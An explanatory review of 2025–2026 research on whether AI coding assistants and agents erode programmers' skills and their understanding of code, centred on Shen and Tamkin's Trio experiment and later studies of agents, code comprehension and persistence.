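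History supports this view. Most engineers lost or never learned these skills, and the profession went on to write far more ambitious software. Another interviewee pointed out a drawback, which is that most engineers no longer deeply understand how programs handle memory. This is partly why engineers like Marit, who can track down a memory leak, are valuable. But an industry can manage with a few specialists in a skill if most engineers rarely need it.

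Engineers rarely need to check a compiler's output because programming languages are precisely defined and compilers follow those definitions very reliably. A request in English leaves many decisions open. If Marit asks an agent to retry failed payments, she has not told it what to do when a payment succeeds but the confirmation gets lost. A careless retry would charge the customer twice. The agent may also write different code if she repeats the request.

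Engineers also keep the source code they give a compiler and edit it to change the program. With an agent, they usually keep the code it produces but may not keep the request. This helps explain why 16 of the 20 engineers Jahan and colleagues interviewed had difficulty recovering the reasons behind AI-generated code.

The compiler analogy is much stronger for the ability to write code than for the ability to judge what could go wrong. Someone who accepts the analogy could argue that a detailed specification and thorough tests can do the job of source code. If the tests cover every behaviour that matters, nobody needs to read the program, and an agent can rewrite it at any time. But someone still has to think of testing for the double charge, which takes knowledge of how payment systems fail and perhaps very little fluency in Rust.

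The engineer who admitted to atrophying was not worried because "those skills could come back if they ever needed to". That is plausible, since people often relearn a skill faster than they first learned it. Gan and Gan's formula does not account for this. In the invented example based on it, five half-years of full practice would raise Marit's weakened skill only from about 80 to about 88. If relearning is much faster than that, atrophy is a smaller problem than the formula implies. But even fast relearning may come too late when a payment service fails at night, and it does not help engineers who never formed the skill.

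One interviewee rejected the idea of getting rusty because it depends on coding someday returning to how it was before Claude 3.5, a model released in 2024, which this engineer did not expect. People can accept this and still worry about supervision, because an engineer who never writes code by hand again may still have to judge a lot of it.

### What agents could do by late 2026

The interviewees were arguing about the agents available in August 2025. METR has since measured progress by a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the time horizon doubled every four months on METR's original chart. At that pace, it would have grown roughly thirteenfold between August 2025 and November 2026. In *AI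 R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues report for METR that public models are still improving quickly at work relevant to AI research, and that their abilities are becoming harder to measure. In 2025, most respondents at Anthropic could fully delegate no more than a fifth of their work. Agents now do most of Addy Osmani's work there, according to Loupia's *Un ingénieur de Claude Code alerte sur les compétences* (2026).

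These gains strengthen the case that writing code by hand is becoming obsolete, but agents are still far less dependable than compilers. By definition, a model fails half of the tasks that are as long as its time horizon. The tasks are also self-contained, and METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* advises comparing the task times with those of a new hire or freelancer, since someone who already knows the project might be faster.

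Real work may be much harder for agents than these tests. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares task lengths estimated from METR's measure with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. For tasks that models complete 80% of the time, Naam finds that the estimated lengths are 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's.

Agents also remain weaker at judgement. METR asked models to design new tests for AI systems, and its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America. This supports distinguishing the ability to write code, which engineers may need less and less, from the ability to judge what is worth building and whether it is sound.

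Anthropic studied its staff again a year later. In *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) found that by August 2026, agents directed by employees worked six hours for every hour their human colleagues worked. Hochstein (2026) notes in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work* that engineers and researchers would each need 424 hours a week to read everything their agents write, and a week has only 168. Much of that text is probably not worth reading, but engineers cannot supervise by reading all of it, and they increasingly have agents review other agents' work.

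*Anthropic 사내 고용 변화* (2026), a detailed Korean summary of the study, describes a comparison that supports the less worried engineers. The researchers compared code written by hand with code written by agents, where the same person had committed both in the same month and the same part of the project. People later deleted or reversed the two kinds at similar rates. If agents make no more mistakes than engineers do, their code may not need unusually expert checking. But people delete or reverse code only when they notice something wrong with it, so if engineers became worse at spotting faults, these rates could fall while the software got worse.

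Anthropic's hiring managers now put more weight on autonomy and judgement, and less on technical expertise and implementation skills. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic doesn't need junior engineers anymore thanks to AI*, co-founder Jack Clark says the company hires more people with long experience because "the returns on intuition are much greater than before". Junior people fell from 27% of technical hires to 9% between early 2025 and mid-2026, although overall technical hiring kept growing.

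Experienced engineers mostly developed their judgement by writing code, so the supervision paradox may be a bigger problem for newer engineers. *The Ladder is Missing Rungs* (Allan, 2026), a conference talk, applies the paradox to junior developers who rely on AI before their own skills have formed. Hochstein points out that if the industry stops hiring juniors, it will eventually run out of senior engineers. Anthropic has taken steps to protect its existing employees from disruption, such as moving them into new roles, but Token Runner's *The Missing Junior* (2026) quotes the company's admission that "none directly address the slowdown in junior hires".

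## The Trio experiment: learning a new library with and without AI

Several engineers Anthropic interviewed in 2025 suspected that Claude was keeping them from learning, but they had nothing to compare themselves with. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) had 52 programmers work with a Python library that none of them knew. They gave half of them an AI assistant, then quizzed everyone without it. Those who had used the assistant averaged about 50%, and the others about 67%. Shen did the research through an Anthropic fellowship and Tamkin works for the company, which had no commercial reason to hope for this result.

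### Trio and the two tasks

Trio is a Python library, a collection of ready-made code that programmers build on. It is used for asynchronous programming, in which a program works on one job while another waits. A program that requests a hundred records over a network spends most of its time waiting for replies, so it finishes much sooner if it sends all the requests at once. Python has a better-known library for this, asyncio. Shen and Tamkin chose Trio because fewer people know it, its designers meant it to be easy to use, and it involves ideas that someone can't pick up just by being fluent in Python.

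Trio's central idea is the nursery, a block of code that starts several jobs together and ends only when all of them have finished. In the first task, participants wrote a timer that printed every passing second while other functions ran. In the second, they wrote a function that fetched records and handled any that were missing. A job started in a nursery doesn't return a result, so they also had to store the data somewhere else, such as in a list. The instructions included starter code and a short explanation of each concept, much like a tutorial for a new tool at work.

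A beginner can easily confuse these two lines:

`nursery.start_soon(timer)`

`nursery.start_soon(timer())`

The first line gives Trio a function to run. In the second, the extra brackets make Python call the function too early, so Trio receives a job that has been created but not started, and reports an error. To fix this without help, a programmer has to work out how a function differs from a job waiting to run, a distinction that comes up throughout asynchronous programming.

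All the participants had used Python for more than a year, wrote it at least weekly, and had tried AI assistants. Anthropic calls them "mostly junior" in its summary, but 29 of the 52 had been coding for at least seven years and only four for three years or less. Both descriptions could be true if many of those years were spent studying or coding as a hobby. Still, the experiment was largely about people like Marit, who can already program and have to learn something new.

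After a short warm-up without AI, participants had up to 35 minutes for the two tasks. Twenty-six of them, chosen at random, got a chat assistant running on GPT-4o, a model OpenAI released in 2024. The assistant could see their code and would write a complete, correct solution to either task if asked. The other 26 had only the instructions and web search. The researchers told everyone to work as fast as possible and paid each person a flat $150.

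The quiz had 14 questions worth 27 points. Some asked about concepts, such as what happens to the rest of a program when one job fails. Others showed a piece of code and asked when each job would start and finish, or what was wrong with it.

### Keeping AI out of the comparison group

Shen and Tamkin ran four pilot studies first, and the hardest problem was getting people to work without AI. In the first pilot, with 39 participants from a crowd-work site, 35% of the no-AI group used AI anyway, copying the instructions out of the window and pasting answers back in. The second pilot had 107 participants and sterner warnings, but about 25% of the no-AI group still cheated. The researchers then moved to another site, where they could record screens, and confirmed from the recordings that the no-AI group followed the rules.

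Cheating of this kind makes AI look less harmful than it is. Suppose AI lowers scores by 17 percentage points, and 30% of the comparison group secretly use it and lose the same 17 points. The measured gap then shrinks to about 12 points. Any online trial that trusts participants not to cheat may have this problem.

In the third pilot, with 20 people, participants scrolled between quiz questions because the code in one revealed the answer to another, so the researchers put the questions on separate pages. They also cut the tasks from five to two, because the AI group had been completing more tasks and so seeing more of Trio.

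In the last pilot, also with 20 people, the AI group was clearly faster (d = 1.11) and did far worse on the quiz (d = 1.7). But many people without AI had lost time on ordinary Python, such as the rules for formatting text, and only 60% of that group finished both tasks. The researchers added hints on those points for the main study, and the large speed advantage disappeared. This suggests that much of it had come from help with ordinary Python rather than Trio.

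In the main study, the group with the AI assistant took about 23 minutes on average and the group without it about 25. If the assistant had no effect on speed, a difference at least that large would occur about 39% of the time (p = 0.391). Everyone with the assistant finished the second task, while four people without it ran out of time.

The gain was small partly because some people spent a long time talking to the assistant. At least one spent a total of 11 minutes writing requests, and some asked as many as 15 questions. Nine people also typed out the assistant's code by hand instead of pasting it. In *How does AI impact skill formation?*, the software engineer Goedecke calculates that AI users were 25% faster if those who mostly retyped the code are excluded. But removing slow people from only one group undoes the random assignment. People who retyped the code scored about the same on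 the quiz as those who pasted it.

### Seventeen points, or a quarter

The difference in quiz scores is much harder to attribute to luck. Its Cohen's d is 0.738, close to what researchers call a large effect. If the assistant made no difference, a gap at least this big would appear in about one in a hundred such trials (p = 0.010).

The result has become known as a 17% drop, and Anthropic itself writes that the AI group scored "17% lower". This understates the drop if readers take it literally. The figure is the distance between 67% and 50%, so it is 17 percentage points. Relative to what the no-AI group achieved, the fall is larger:

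(67 − 50) / 67 = 25%

So for every four points that people without the assistant earned, people with it earned about three.

The 17 is also slightly off. Shen and Tamkin report a difference of 4.15 points on the 27-point quiz and convert this into 17%, but the division gives a smaller number:

4.15 / 27 = 15.4%

A gap of 17 percentage points would need a difference of about 4.6 points. Anthropic describes its chart as showing about 65% for the no-AI group, which fits the 4.15-point difference better than the 67% in its text. Using 65%, the relative fall is about 24%, so "about a quarter" is right with either figure.

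The size of the effect is uncertain because the groups were small. The 95% confidence interval for the gap, estimated from the published figures, runs from roughly 1 to 7 points, so the assistant may have lowered scores by as little as 4% of the available marks or as much as 27%. The standard deviation of individual scores, estimated from the same figures, was about 5.6 points. If scores follow a bell curve, about 23% of the AI group did better than the average person without AI.

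Random assignment had also left the groups a little uneven. Before the experiment, six people in the no-AI group and three in the AI group got full marks on a five-question check of asynchronous programming, but the AI group was faster in the warm-up. Such differences are normal with 26 people in each group, and adjusting for warm-up time barely changed the effect (d = 0.725).

*Reviewing "How AI Impacts Skill Formation"*, a detailed critique on a programmer's blog, argues that the drop in quiz scores is too large to believe, because everyone would notice in daily life if AI impaired learning that much. But the quiz covered a library that participants had first seen within the past hour, and scoring a quarter lower on it is much less serious than becoming a quarter worse at programming. An engineer could learn that much less about every new tool and not notice until something broke.

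The participants noticed the difference in learning to some extent. Those without AI rated their learning higher, although both groups said they had enjoyed the tasks. One person with the assistant wrote that they had become "lazy" and had read the introduction to Trio less closely than usual. Another was surprised not to have gained a deeper understanding of the command that starts a job in a nursery.

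### What errors teach

The gap was widest on the debugging questions and narrowest on those about reading code. Shen and Tamkin had not planned this comparison, so it deserves less weight than the overall result, but their explanation is plausible. Both groups read plenty of code during the tasks, while the people without AI also had to fix their own mistakes. The group without AI ran into a median of three errors, compared with one in the AI group. Ten of the 12 people who finished both tasks without any errors had the assistant.

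Many errors were just misspelled names, and fixing those teaches nothing about Trio. But people without AI also ran into many more errors specific to asynchronous code, such as the one caused by the extra brackets. Another common error comes from leaving out the keyword `await`, which makes Python create the job without running it and warn that it was never awaited. Several quiz questions covered the same ideas, so anyone who had fixed such an error an hour earlier had already practised for them.

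The reviewer doubts this explanation because of four people who repeatedly asked the assistant to check or repair their code. They spent longer on the tasks than any other AI users and, by the reviewer's reading, met the most errors, yet they scored lowest of all. This is a good argument that errors don't teach people automatically. But Shen and Tamkin attribute the learning to resolving errors independently, and these four left that to the assistant. Seven others asked only conceptual questions. They also made many errors, but fixed them alone and averaged 65%.

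*The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (Oertel, Klünder and Hebig, 2026) provides some independent support. In that study, 35 people wrote small programs and later searched them for planted bugs, and five said that their own earlier mistakes had shown them where to look. But people may also be able to gain this knowledge without making many errors. The two highest scorers among the AI users' groups let the assistant write their code and then questioned it about the result, so they probably made few errors themselves. Nobody has yet tested the explanation directly in the Trio setting, for example by giving some participants working code and others the same code with faults to repair.

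### Six ways of using the assistant

Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted the AI users into six patterns:

| Pattern | What people did | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delegation | Had the assistant write all the code | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Progressive reliance | Asked a question or two, then handed over all the coding | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
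| Iterative debugging | Had the assistant repeatedly check or repair code | 4 | 31 min | 24% |
| Conceptual inquiry | Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
| Hybrid code and explanation | Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Generation then comprehension | Had the assistant write code, then asked about it | 2 | 24 min | 86% |

These groups account for 24 of the 26 people. Weighting each score by the number of people in the group gives almost exactly the average for everyone with the assistant:

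(4 × 39 + 4 × 35 + 4 × 24 + 7 × 65 + 3 × 68 + 2 × 86) / 24 = 51%

This average doesn't describe a typical AI user well, because no group scored near it. The 12 people in the first three patterns averaged 33%, and the 12 in the other three averaged 69%, about the same as the people who had no AI.

Participants chose how to use the assistant, so the results don't show that it harms only those who delegate, or that anyone can avoid the harm by asking for explanations. Those who asked about concepts may have been more curious or experienced to begin with. Comparing them with the whole no-AI group is unfair because that group also includes the sort of people who would have delegated if they had had the assistant.

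Suppose both groups contain equal numbers of "askers" and "delegators", and the no-AI group averages 66%. Without AI, askers might have scored 80% and delegators 52%. The assistant would then have lowered askers' scores by 11 points, since they scored 69% with it, and delegators' scores by 19. Alternatively, askers might have scored 69% without AI and delegators 63%. In that case, the assistant would have made no difference to askers' scores and lowered delegators' by 30 points. Both possibilities fit the trial's results equally well, but they have quite different implications for an engineer who is careful to ask for explanations.

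People's starting ability seems to have affected both how they worked and how they scored. In both main groups, people who spent more time actively writing code scored lower on the quiz. Shen and Tamkin attribute this to experienced programmers writing faster and knowing more at the start. The same difference could also affect how people used the assistant. Someone who is lost is likely to keep pasting in error messages, and would probably have scored poorly without an assistant too.

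The groups are also tiny. Given the spread in individual scores, an average of two people has a standard error of about 15 percentage points, so the 86% could easily have been 70%. The reviewer suggests that those two did better because they asked questions after seeing the code instead of requesting code and explanation at once, and people ask better questions about something in front of them. But this compares two people with three, and the reviewer concedes that the patterns might be statistical artifacts.

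Anthropic states that the analysis draws no causal link between the patterns and learning. Yao also treats the overall difference as causal and the contrast between patterns as descriptive. Shen and Tamkin are less careful in their abstract, where they write that three of the patterns "preserve learning outcomes". *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) identifies the same limit in a wider set of trials, which randomized the tools or the type of feedback but not how people thought. Advice to imitate the high scorers is therefore still a reasonable guess. To test whether asking questions protects learning, researchers would have to randomly assign people to ask questions or delegate, and check that they complied.

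### Objections to the trial

The most serious criticism of the design is the reviewer's point that the people without AI worked in a browser-based tool for job interviews, which apparently lacked the automatic completion programmers have had for decades. On this view, the trial compared having tools with having none. Worse tools would normally be a handicap, and the no-AI group still scored higher. But if people learn from errors, a bare editor may have helped them learn by causing more. Before 2025, Marit worked with a good code editor and colleagues, and the trial doesn't show how she would have compared with an AI user then. Still, the bare editor probably explains only a small part of the gap in scores, because the typing errors a better editor prevents are the least instructive ones.

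The time limit and the pay also encouraged people to skip learning Trio. The instructions urged those with the assistant to use it to finish quickly, and nobody earned more for doing well on the quiz, although Anthropic says participants knew there would be one. One participant wrote that they had wanted to understand Trio better but didn't have time. An engineer who must maintain the code for years has more reason to understand it, but many engineers also work to deadlines, so the time pressure was partly realistic.

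Goedecke accepts that people who delegate learn less from each task, but adds that employers pay engineers to deliver working software. Faster engineers might also make up the loss by doing more tasks. In his example, AI users learn 75% as much per task, which matches the ratio of the two quiz averages. They would need to complete a third more tasks in the same time to learn as much overall, but the AI group in the trial was only about 9% faster. Even the people who delegated everything could have done just 1.3 times as many tasks as the no-AI group, and they scored about 40% lower on the quiz. Faster tools would make it easier to catch up, provided that each extra task teaches something new.

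The quiz had no questions on writing code. Shen and Tamkin left them out so that small syntax mistakes, which anyone can look up, wouldn't affect the scores. Some critics think this favoured the people without AI. Engineer's Codex's *The truth about AI and skill retention* notes that AI helps most with producing correct code quickly. But the quiz measured unassisted performance, and the no-AI group had mostly practised writing Trio code by hand, so questions on writing code might well have widened the gap.

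GPT-4o was an old model when the paper came out, and Goedecke wonders why researchers funded by Anthropic didn't use a better one. The choice of model hardly matters for people who delegated, since GPT-4o could solve both tasks, but a newer model might give clearer explanations to people who ask for them. The change from chat to coding agents is more important. Shen and Tamkin expect agents to reduce learning further, because users no longer have to think about how to phrase each request. Later trials such as *(Im)Paired Programming* (2026) have tested agents directly.

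In all three bands of experience, people without AI had the higher average quiz score. *Opinionated Read*, another critical blog post, suggests that beginners may escape the harm, because among people with one to three years of experience, the assistant seemed to save a lot of time without a significant loss on the quiz. But only four participants had so little experience, two in each group, so almost no difference between them could have reached significance.

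The same post questions whether recalling facts straight after a task counts as skill. Knowing what happens when a job in a nursery fails is part of being able to use Trio, but an engineer also needs to apply that knowledge weeks later in a much larger program. Shen and Tamkin say that skills ideally form over months or years. Their trial measured an early stage of skill formation and provides no evidence about atrophy, because none of the participants already knew how to use Trio.

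### Later tests of memory and understanding

Bergh and Vassar (2026), in *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT*, repeated their quiz after two days. With colleagues at the University of New South Wales, they gave 55 computer science students three short exercises in the language C, with either ChatGPT or an ordinary web search. The students with ChatGPT wrote better code, scoring 89% against 69%, but remembered less about it:

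| Recall quiz | With ChatGPT | With web search |
|---|---|---|
| Straight after the exercises | 41% | 53% |
| 48 hours later | 39% | 52% |

The differences, 0.71 and 0.77 standard deviations, are about as large as in the Trio trial, and they did not shrink over time. The ChatGPT users learned less during the session but forgot no faster than the others.

This makes it less likely that the gap in the Trio trial would have disappeared overnight, but the two experiments differ. The ChatGPT users spent about 16 minutes on the exercises and the others 24, so part of their disadvantage may come from spending less time with the material. In the Trio trial the times were nearly equal, so time can explain little of the gap. The students' quiz also tested memory for details of the code they had submitted, as well as general concepts. After two days, 41% of the ChatGPT users could not recall any line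 of their own programs, compared with 4% of the others, though professional engineers also forget many lines they wrote without help.

Not every study has found a loss. Bergh and Vassar describe an early experiment on novices learning Python, in which AI improved their coding and had no significant effect on what they retained, either immediately or a week later. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* summarizes a much larger trial in high-school mathematics that, like the Trio experiment, did find a loss. The unassisted exam scores of about a thousand students fell by 17% after they had practised with a basic GPT-4 tutor.

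Oertel and colleagues tested whether people understand the code they have produced, rather than how well they learn a library. Each participant wrote one small Java program alone and another with a chat assistant, and only read the description of a third task. The researchers planted bugs in both programs and in a ready-made solution to the third task. People found 88.5% of the bugs in code they had written alone, 80% in code they had written with the assistant, and 66.9% in code they had never seen. They also took longer to find each bug in the assisted code than in their own. Prompting and checking evidently taught them something about the program, though less than writing it did.

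Each person worked both with and without AI, so differences in ability between people matter less here than in the Trio trial. But the programs were very short, and the difference in search time between self-written and assisted code was only just significant (p = 0.043). Oertel and colleagues also cite a study by Alakmeh and others that found no major difference in comprehension with and without AI. That study had only 21 participants, so it could easily have missed a gap as large as the one Shen and Tamkin measured.

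## Experiments with coding agents and code understanding

In the Trio experiment and in the study by Oertel and colleagues, people asked a chat assistant questions and worked its answers into their programs themselves. An engineer who uses an agent may write a single request, see no errors and never read the code. If people learn mainly by resolving errors, as Shen and Tamkin suspect, they should learn even less from agents than from chat. But Oertel and colleagues point out that a stronger model may write code closer to what developers expect, which would make it easier to understand.

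Appelt and Glauben (2026), in *From Assistants to Agents*, had 24 developers do tasks in an unfamiliar project with either Copilot Ask, which answers questions inside the editor, or Copilot Agent. Compared with Ask, the agent cut the average time by 61.7% and the developers' workload ratings by 57.4%, without significantly improving the code's correctness. Developers also moved from active collaboration to passive supervision, but this change in behaviour doesn't establish that they understood the result less.

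### Fifty-four students and a board game

*(Im)Paired Programming*, a July 2026 experiment, tested students' understanding of code. The researchers recruited 59 computer science students, from undergraduates to doctoral students, at two American colleges and dropped five who failed attention checks. On average, the students had been coding for 5.4 years and using AI to code for 16 months.

Each student had 50 minutes to build a web version of "zic-zac-zoe", a variant of tic-tac-toe on a five-by-five board where players place two symbols per turn. The researchers randomly assigned each student one of two assistants, both running on GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025. One was an agent that edited the student's files, summarized its changes and let the student accept or reject them. The other was a chatbot that could not see the student's code and gave only syntax help and generic snippets of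 up to five lines, so students using it still had to write the program. The researchers gave this comparison group some AI help partly to limit cheating, a problem Shen and Tamkin also had.

Students then answered 12 unannounced questions about their own code, which they could now see only in snippets included in the questions. Finally, they had 20 minutes to add a new winning rule, coloured symbols and a reset button, and this time everyone used the restricted chatbot.

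Those with the agent finished the first task sooner and met more of its requirements. They wrote 5.8 requests on average, half as many as the chatbot users. But they understood their code less well:

| Question about the student's own code | Agent | Chatbot | Cohen's d |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which of these names appear in it? | 70% | 79% | 0.59 |
| Which of two equivalent snippets is yours? | 59% | 96% | 1.87 |
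| What is this part for? | 63% | 86% | 0.83 |
| What would happen if this part changed? | 74% | 75% | 0.03 |

With each question type weighted equally, the averages are about 67% and 84%. The overall effect is large (d > 0.8).

The widest gap, on the second question, is probably the least worrying. Guessing would give 50%, so agent users could barely recognize their own code. But both snippets did the same thing, and a student who picked the wrong one might still know what it did. Failing to say what a part is for is more serious. The groups scored almost the same on the last question, which comes closest to what an engineer needs to know before changing a program. The researchers suggest that these questions may have been too easy, or that agent users understood how the website behaved without knowing the code. If the second explanation is right, the loss is narrower than the overall figure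 implies.

Agent users also had more code to remember, because their game logic averaged about 125 lines, compared with 83 for chatbot users. In the study, how much of the task a student had completed barely predicted comprehension. Code length might still matter, because agent users with shorter code understood it better than those with longer code.

In the extension task, the agent group scored only about 4 percentage points higher, and the true difference could plausibly lie anywhere from 16 points lower to 24 points higher. The researchers' statistical model splits this small difference into a gain from starting with a better program, a loss from understanding it less, and a remainder:

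17.7 − 20.4 + 6.5 = 3.8 points

On this estimate, poor understanding cancelled out the advantage of the agent's better code. The model adjusts for background quiz scores, but the researchers could not randomly assign understanding, so some other difference between students may account for part of the 20 points.

With the agent, students who had done poorly on the background quiz submitted games as accurate as those of the strongest students, but understood them less. A teacher or employer could not have told the two groups apart from the games alone. Agent users rated their own understanding lower than chatbot users rated theirs, and across both groups these ratings matched the test results fairly well. Self-reports may be more trustworthy about code someone has just produced than about a skill that fades over years. Agent users still preferred the agent. One rarely reviewed its changes despite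 knowing that this would be "detrimental in the long run".

The experiment did not test long-term effects. The researchers warn only that the same pattern could impede skill formation if it persists, and they propose quizzing people repeatedly over a series of projects. The participants were students working for course credit on a game they would never have to maintain.

### Code that somebody else inherits

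Software usually outlasts its author's time on the project, so other people need to be able to work with it. *Echoes of AI* (Borg, Hewett and colleagues, 2025) tested how well developers could extend code that others had written with or without AI. The experiment had 151 participants, 95% of them professional developers. In the first phase, 76 people added a feature to a small recipe website written in Java, about half of them with an AI assistant. In the second, 75 others each received one of these solutions at random and had to extend it without AI.

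| Second phase | Code written with AI | Code written without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Median time to extend it | 136 min | 173 min |
| Code quality afterwards (1–10) | 8.49 | 8.44 |
| Share of code covered by tests | 70% | 70% |
| Developers' rating of their own productivity (1–5) | 3.95 | 4.06 |

None of these differences was statistically significant. The quality score comes from CodeScene, the company where Borg works, and falls when code contains known warning signs such as deep nesting.

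This is reassuring about the code, but the experiment could have missed a moderate problem. Borg and colleagues wanted 128 people in the second phase but had 75, which gave them only a 57% chance of detecting a medium-sized effect. The 95% confidence interval for the 37-minute difference runs from 90 minutes faster to 38 minutes slower. Many participants took breaks, so the researchers often had to rely on participants' own estimates of their working time. In the first phase, people who preferred AI used it, so the two sets of programs came from different kinds of developers. However, the AI group included fewer advanced Java programmers, which should have made its code worse if the imbalance had any effect.

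The participants worked in late 2024, mostly with Copilot and ChatGPT, and nobody gave an agent the whole task. Later evidence on agents is less reassuring. In *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?* (2026), Patel, Hou and colleagues removed working functions from real projects and had agents rewrite them. They then gave an agent a further task that built on either the rewritten code or the human original. In 12 of 16 combinations of model and test collection, the agent succeeded less often on agent-written code, by up to 13.1 percentage points. Standard complexity measures generally did not explain the failures. Small differences in how the code checked inputs and handled errors predicted them better, and a human reviewer could easily miss those differences. But no humans took part in the follow-on tasks, and people may have trouble with different things.

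Records from real projects show a similar pattern. *AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?* (2026) reports that after projects adopted agents, warnings from automated code checkers rose by about 18% and a measure of how hard code is to follow rose by about 35%. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026) reports that on several measures of quality and maintenance, agents differ more from each other than from people, so a team's choice of agent may matter more than whether it uses one.

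Borg and colleagues also worried that developers who hand over more of their thinking build up "cognitive debt", a shortfall in their understanding of their own software. Their experiment could not detect this, because everyone in the second phase was new to the code, and a program can be sound even when its author doesn't understand it. The experiment measured how hard a program is for a newcomer to work with, while *(Im)Paired Programming* measured how well people know a program they produced themselves.

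Suppose Marit's agent writes clean code for retrying failed payments. A colleague who inherits it can learn it as quickly as if Marit had written it by hand. But nobody on the team already knows the code, as Marit would if she had written it. If it fails at night and she gets the call, she has to study it much as the colleague would.

How much of an author's advantage survives depends on how involved the author was. Oertel and colleagues estimate that people needed 87.2 seconds to find each bug in unseen code, 41.6 in code they had written with a chat assistant, and 32.5 in code they had written alone. The assisted authors therefore kept most of the usual advantage over a stranger:

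(87.2 − 41.6) / (87.2 − 32.5) = 83%

The assistant had also saved them about ten minutes of programming, and they spent only half a minute longer searching for bugs, although they missed more of them. This drawback is small for a short program that someone looks at again the same day, but it would probably grow with longer programs and less involvement. People who relied heavily on the assistant's code and copied the task description into their requests took longer to find bugs. One participant submitted a program as soon as it passed the tests and called the rest "a problem for my future self".

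### What professionals could explain

There is less evidence on professionals who use agents. In *Beyond the Prompt*, Qiao, Haque and Hundhausen (2026) observed ten web developers with an average of 6.5 years' experience. In March 2026, each spent up to two hours and 15 minutes adding features to an unfamiliar golf application of about 67,000 lines, using Copilot's agent with Claude Sonnet 4.6. The researchers ran 136 automated tests on the results and graded the developers' explanations of their first two tasks from 0 to 14.

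One developer passed 112 tests but scored 0 on understanding, explaining, "No understanding; I didn't really look at any files." Another passed only 31 tests but scored 10. Working code and understanding don't always go together, even among experienced people, but the developer who scored 0 was an exception, and the other nine averaged about 9.7 points. Four of those nine did well on both measures, averaging 104.5 tests passed and 10.8 points, although they had source code open for just 1.5% of the session. They spent about a quarter of their time watching the agent work, and they checked the running application and ran tests themselves.

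Professional developers can evidently describe an agent's work reasonably well after hardly reading the code. Describing the work is a lower standard than being able to repair the code, and six of the 14 points were for explaining how the developers had worked rather than how the solution worked. The developers all used an agent for the tasks, so the study also can't show whether they would have understood more if they had written the code themselves.

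*Faster but Not Wiser* (Qiao, Shihab and colleagues, 2025) found no significant loss of understanding when students used Copilot's suggestions and chat, an earlier style of assistant than coding agents. Fifteen graduate students added one feature to an unfamiliar web application alone, then a similar one with Copilot. They passed an average of 7.2 of 13 tests with Copilot and 4.2 without it. On questions about the application, they scored 48% with Copilot and 52% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.59).

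But fifteen people are too few to rule out a moderate loss. The students also always worked without Copilot first, so they already knew the application when they took the second quiz. This should have raised their scores and may have hidden some harm caused by Copilot. In the Copilot session, the eight students who understood the application best returned an average of 10.8 times to inspect code after writing it, compared with 2.3 times for the other seven. Inspecting code may have helped those eight understand it, or they may have known better where to look.

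### Understanding a program and being able to program

An engineer who changes employers understands none of the new company's software at first, but has lost no skill. Their skill shows in how quickly they come to understand it. Similarly, a developer who can't explain the program an agent wrote yesterday may be as skilled as ever. They can learn that program by spending a day reading it, whereas rebuilding a weakened skill takes practice on many programs.

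Most of the experiments with agents measure only understanding of a particular program. In *(Im)Paired Programming*, students who did better on the background quiz understood their games better with either assistant. This shows that skill still helps people understand code, but not that failing to understand code reduces skill.

The most likely connection is the loss of practice and incidental learning that Mehra and colleagues describe. An engineer gets to know a program by reading its code, predicting what it will do and finding out why it fails, and the same work maintains her general skills. Marit loses little by skipping that work on one program, but she could lose a lot by skipping it on every program for two years.

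Poor understanding can also lead to more delegation. Marit never learned how the retry code works, so changing it by hand would take her a morning of reading, while the agent needs a few minutes. She delegates the change and ends up knowing even less about the code. Each decision is sensible, and this cycle can begin while her skills are intact. Oertel and colleagues cite a survey of 299 science and engineering students by Choudhuri and others, who propose a similar cycle for skill itself. In it, students who used AI routinely because they trusted it reported less reflection and critical thinking. But students who already reflected less may have been quicker to trust AI.

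To learn whether poor understanding turns into lost skill, researchers would have to test people without AI on a program that is new to them. Repeated quizzes on people's own code would not show this, because scores could fall just because people read less of their code each time.

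## Experiments on giving up after AI help is removed

Most of the evidence on motivation so far consists of engineers describing their own feelings. Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) instead measured behavior in three randomized experiments, reported in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*. They gave people about ten minutes of AI help with fractions or reading questions, took it away, and counted how many of the next three problems people solved or skipped.

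The paper came out in April 2026. It has since passed peer review, and the researchers presented it at the Conference on Language Modeling in October, according to Live Science's *10 minutes is all it takes for AI assistance to erode your motivation*. The 1,222 participants were people in the United States who take part in paid online studies on the site Prolific. The researchers did not select them for programming experience.

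### Fifteen fraction problems

Experiment 1 had 354 participants and 15 problems, which began with simple sums such as 3/5 + 1/4 and soon required several steps. The researchers randomly assigned 191 people to work on the first 12 problems with GPT-5, an OpenAI model, in a side panel. The assistant already had each problem and its solution, so a participant could type "answer?" and copy the reply. The other 163 worked alone. Anyone who got a problem wrong saw the correct solution, and anyone could press a button to skip. The researchers told everyone that their pay did not depend on how many problems they got right.

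After the twelfth problem, the assistant disappeared without warning. The instructions had mentioned that it would be unavailable for some problems, but not which ones. Everyone then had three problems to solve unaided, starting with this one:

(2/3 + 1/4) × 3/5 = 11/12 × 3/5 = 11/20

People who had used the assistant solved 57% of these problems and skipped 20%. The control group solved 73% and skipped 11%. Cohen's d is 0.42 for solving and 0.25 for skipping.

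The way the researchers excluded participants probably inflated these gaps. They dropped anyone who failed an attention check or solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, to remove people who could not do basic fractions. But people with the assistant could pass by copying its answers. The rule removed 41 of the 163 controls (25%) and only six of the 191 people with AI (3%), so the AI group kept nearly all its weakest members.

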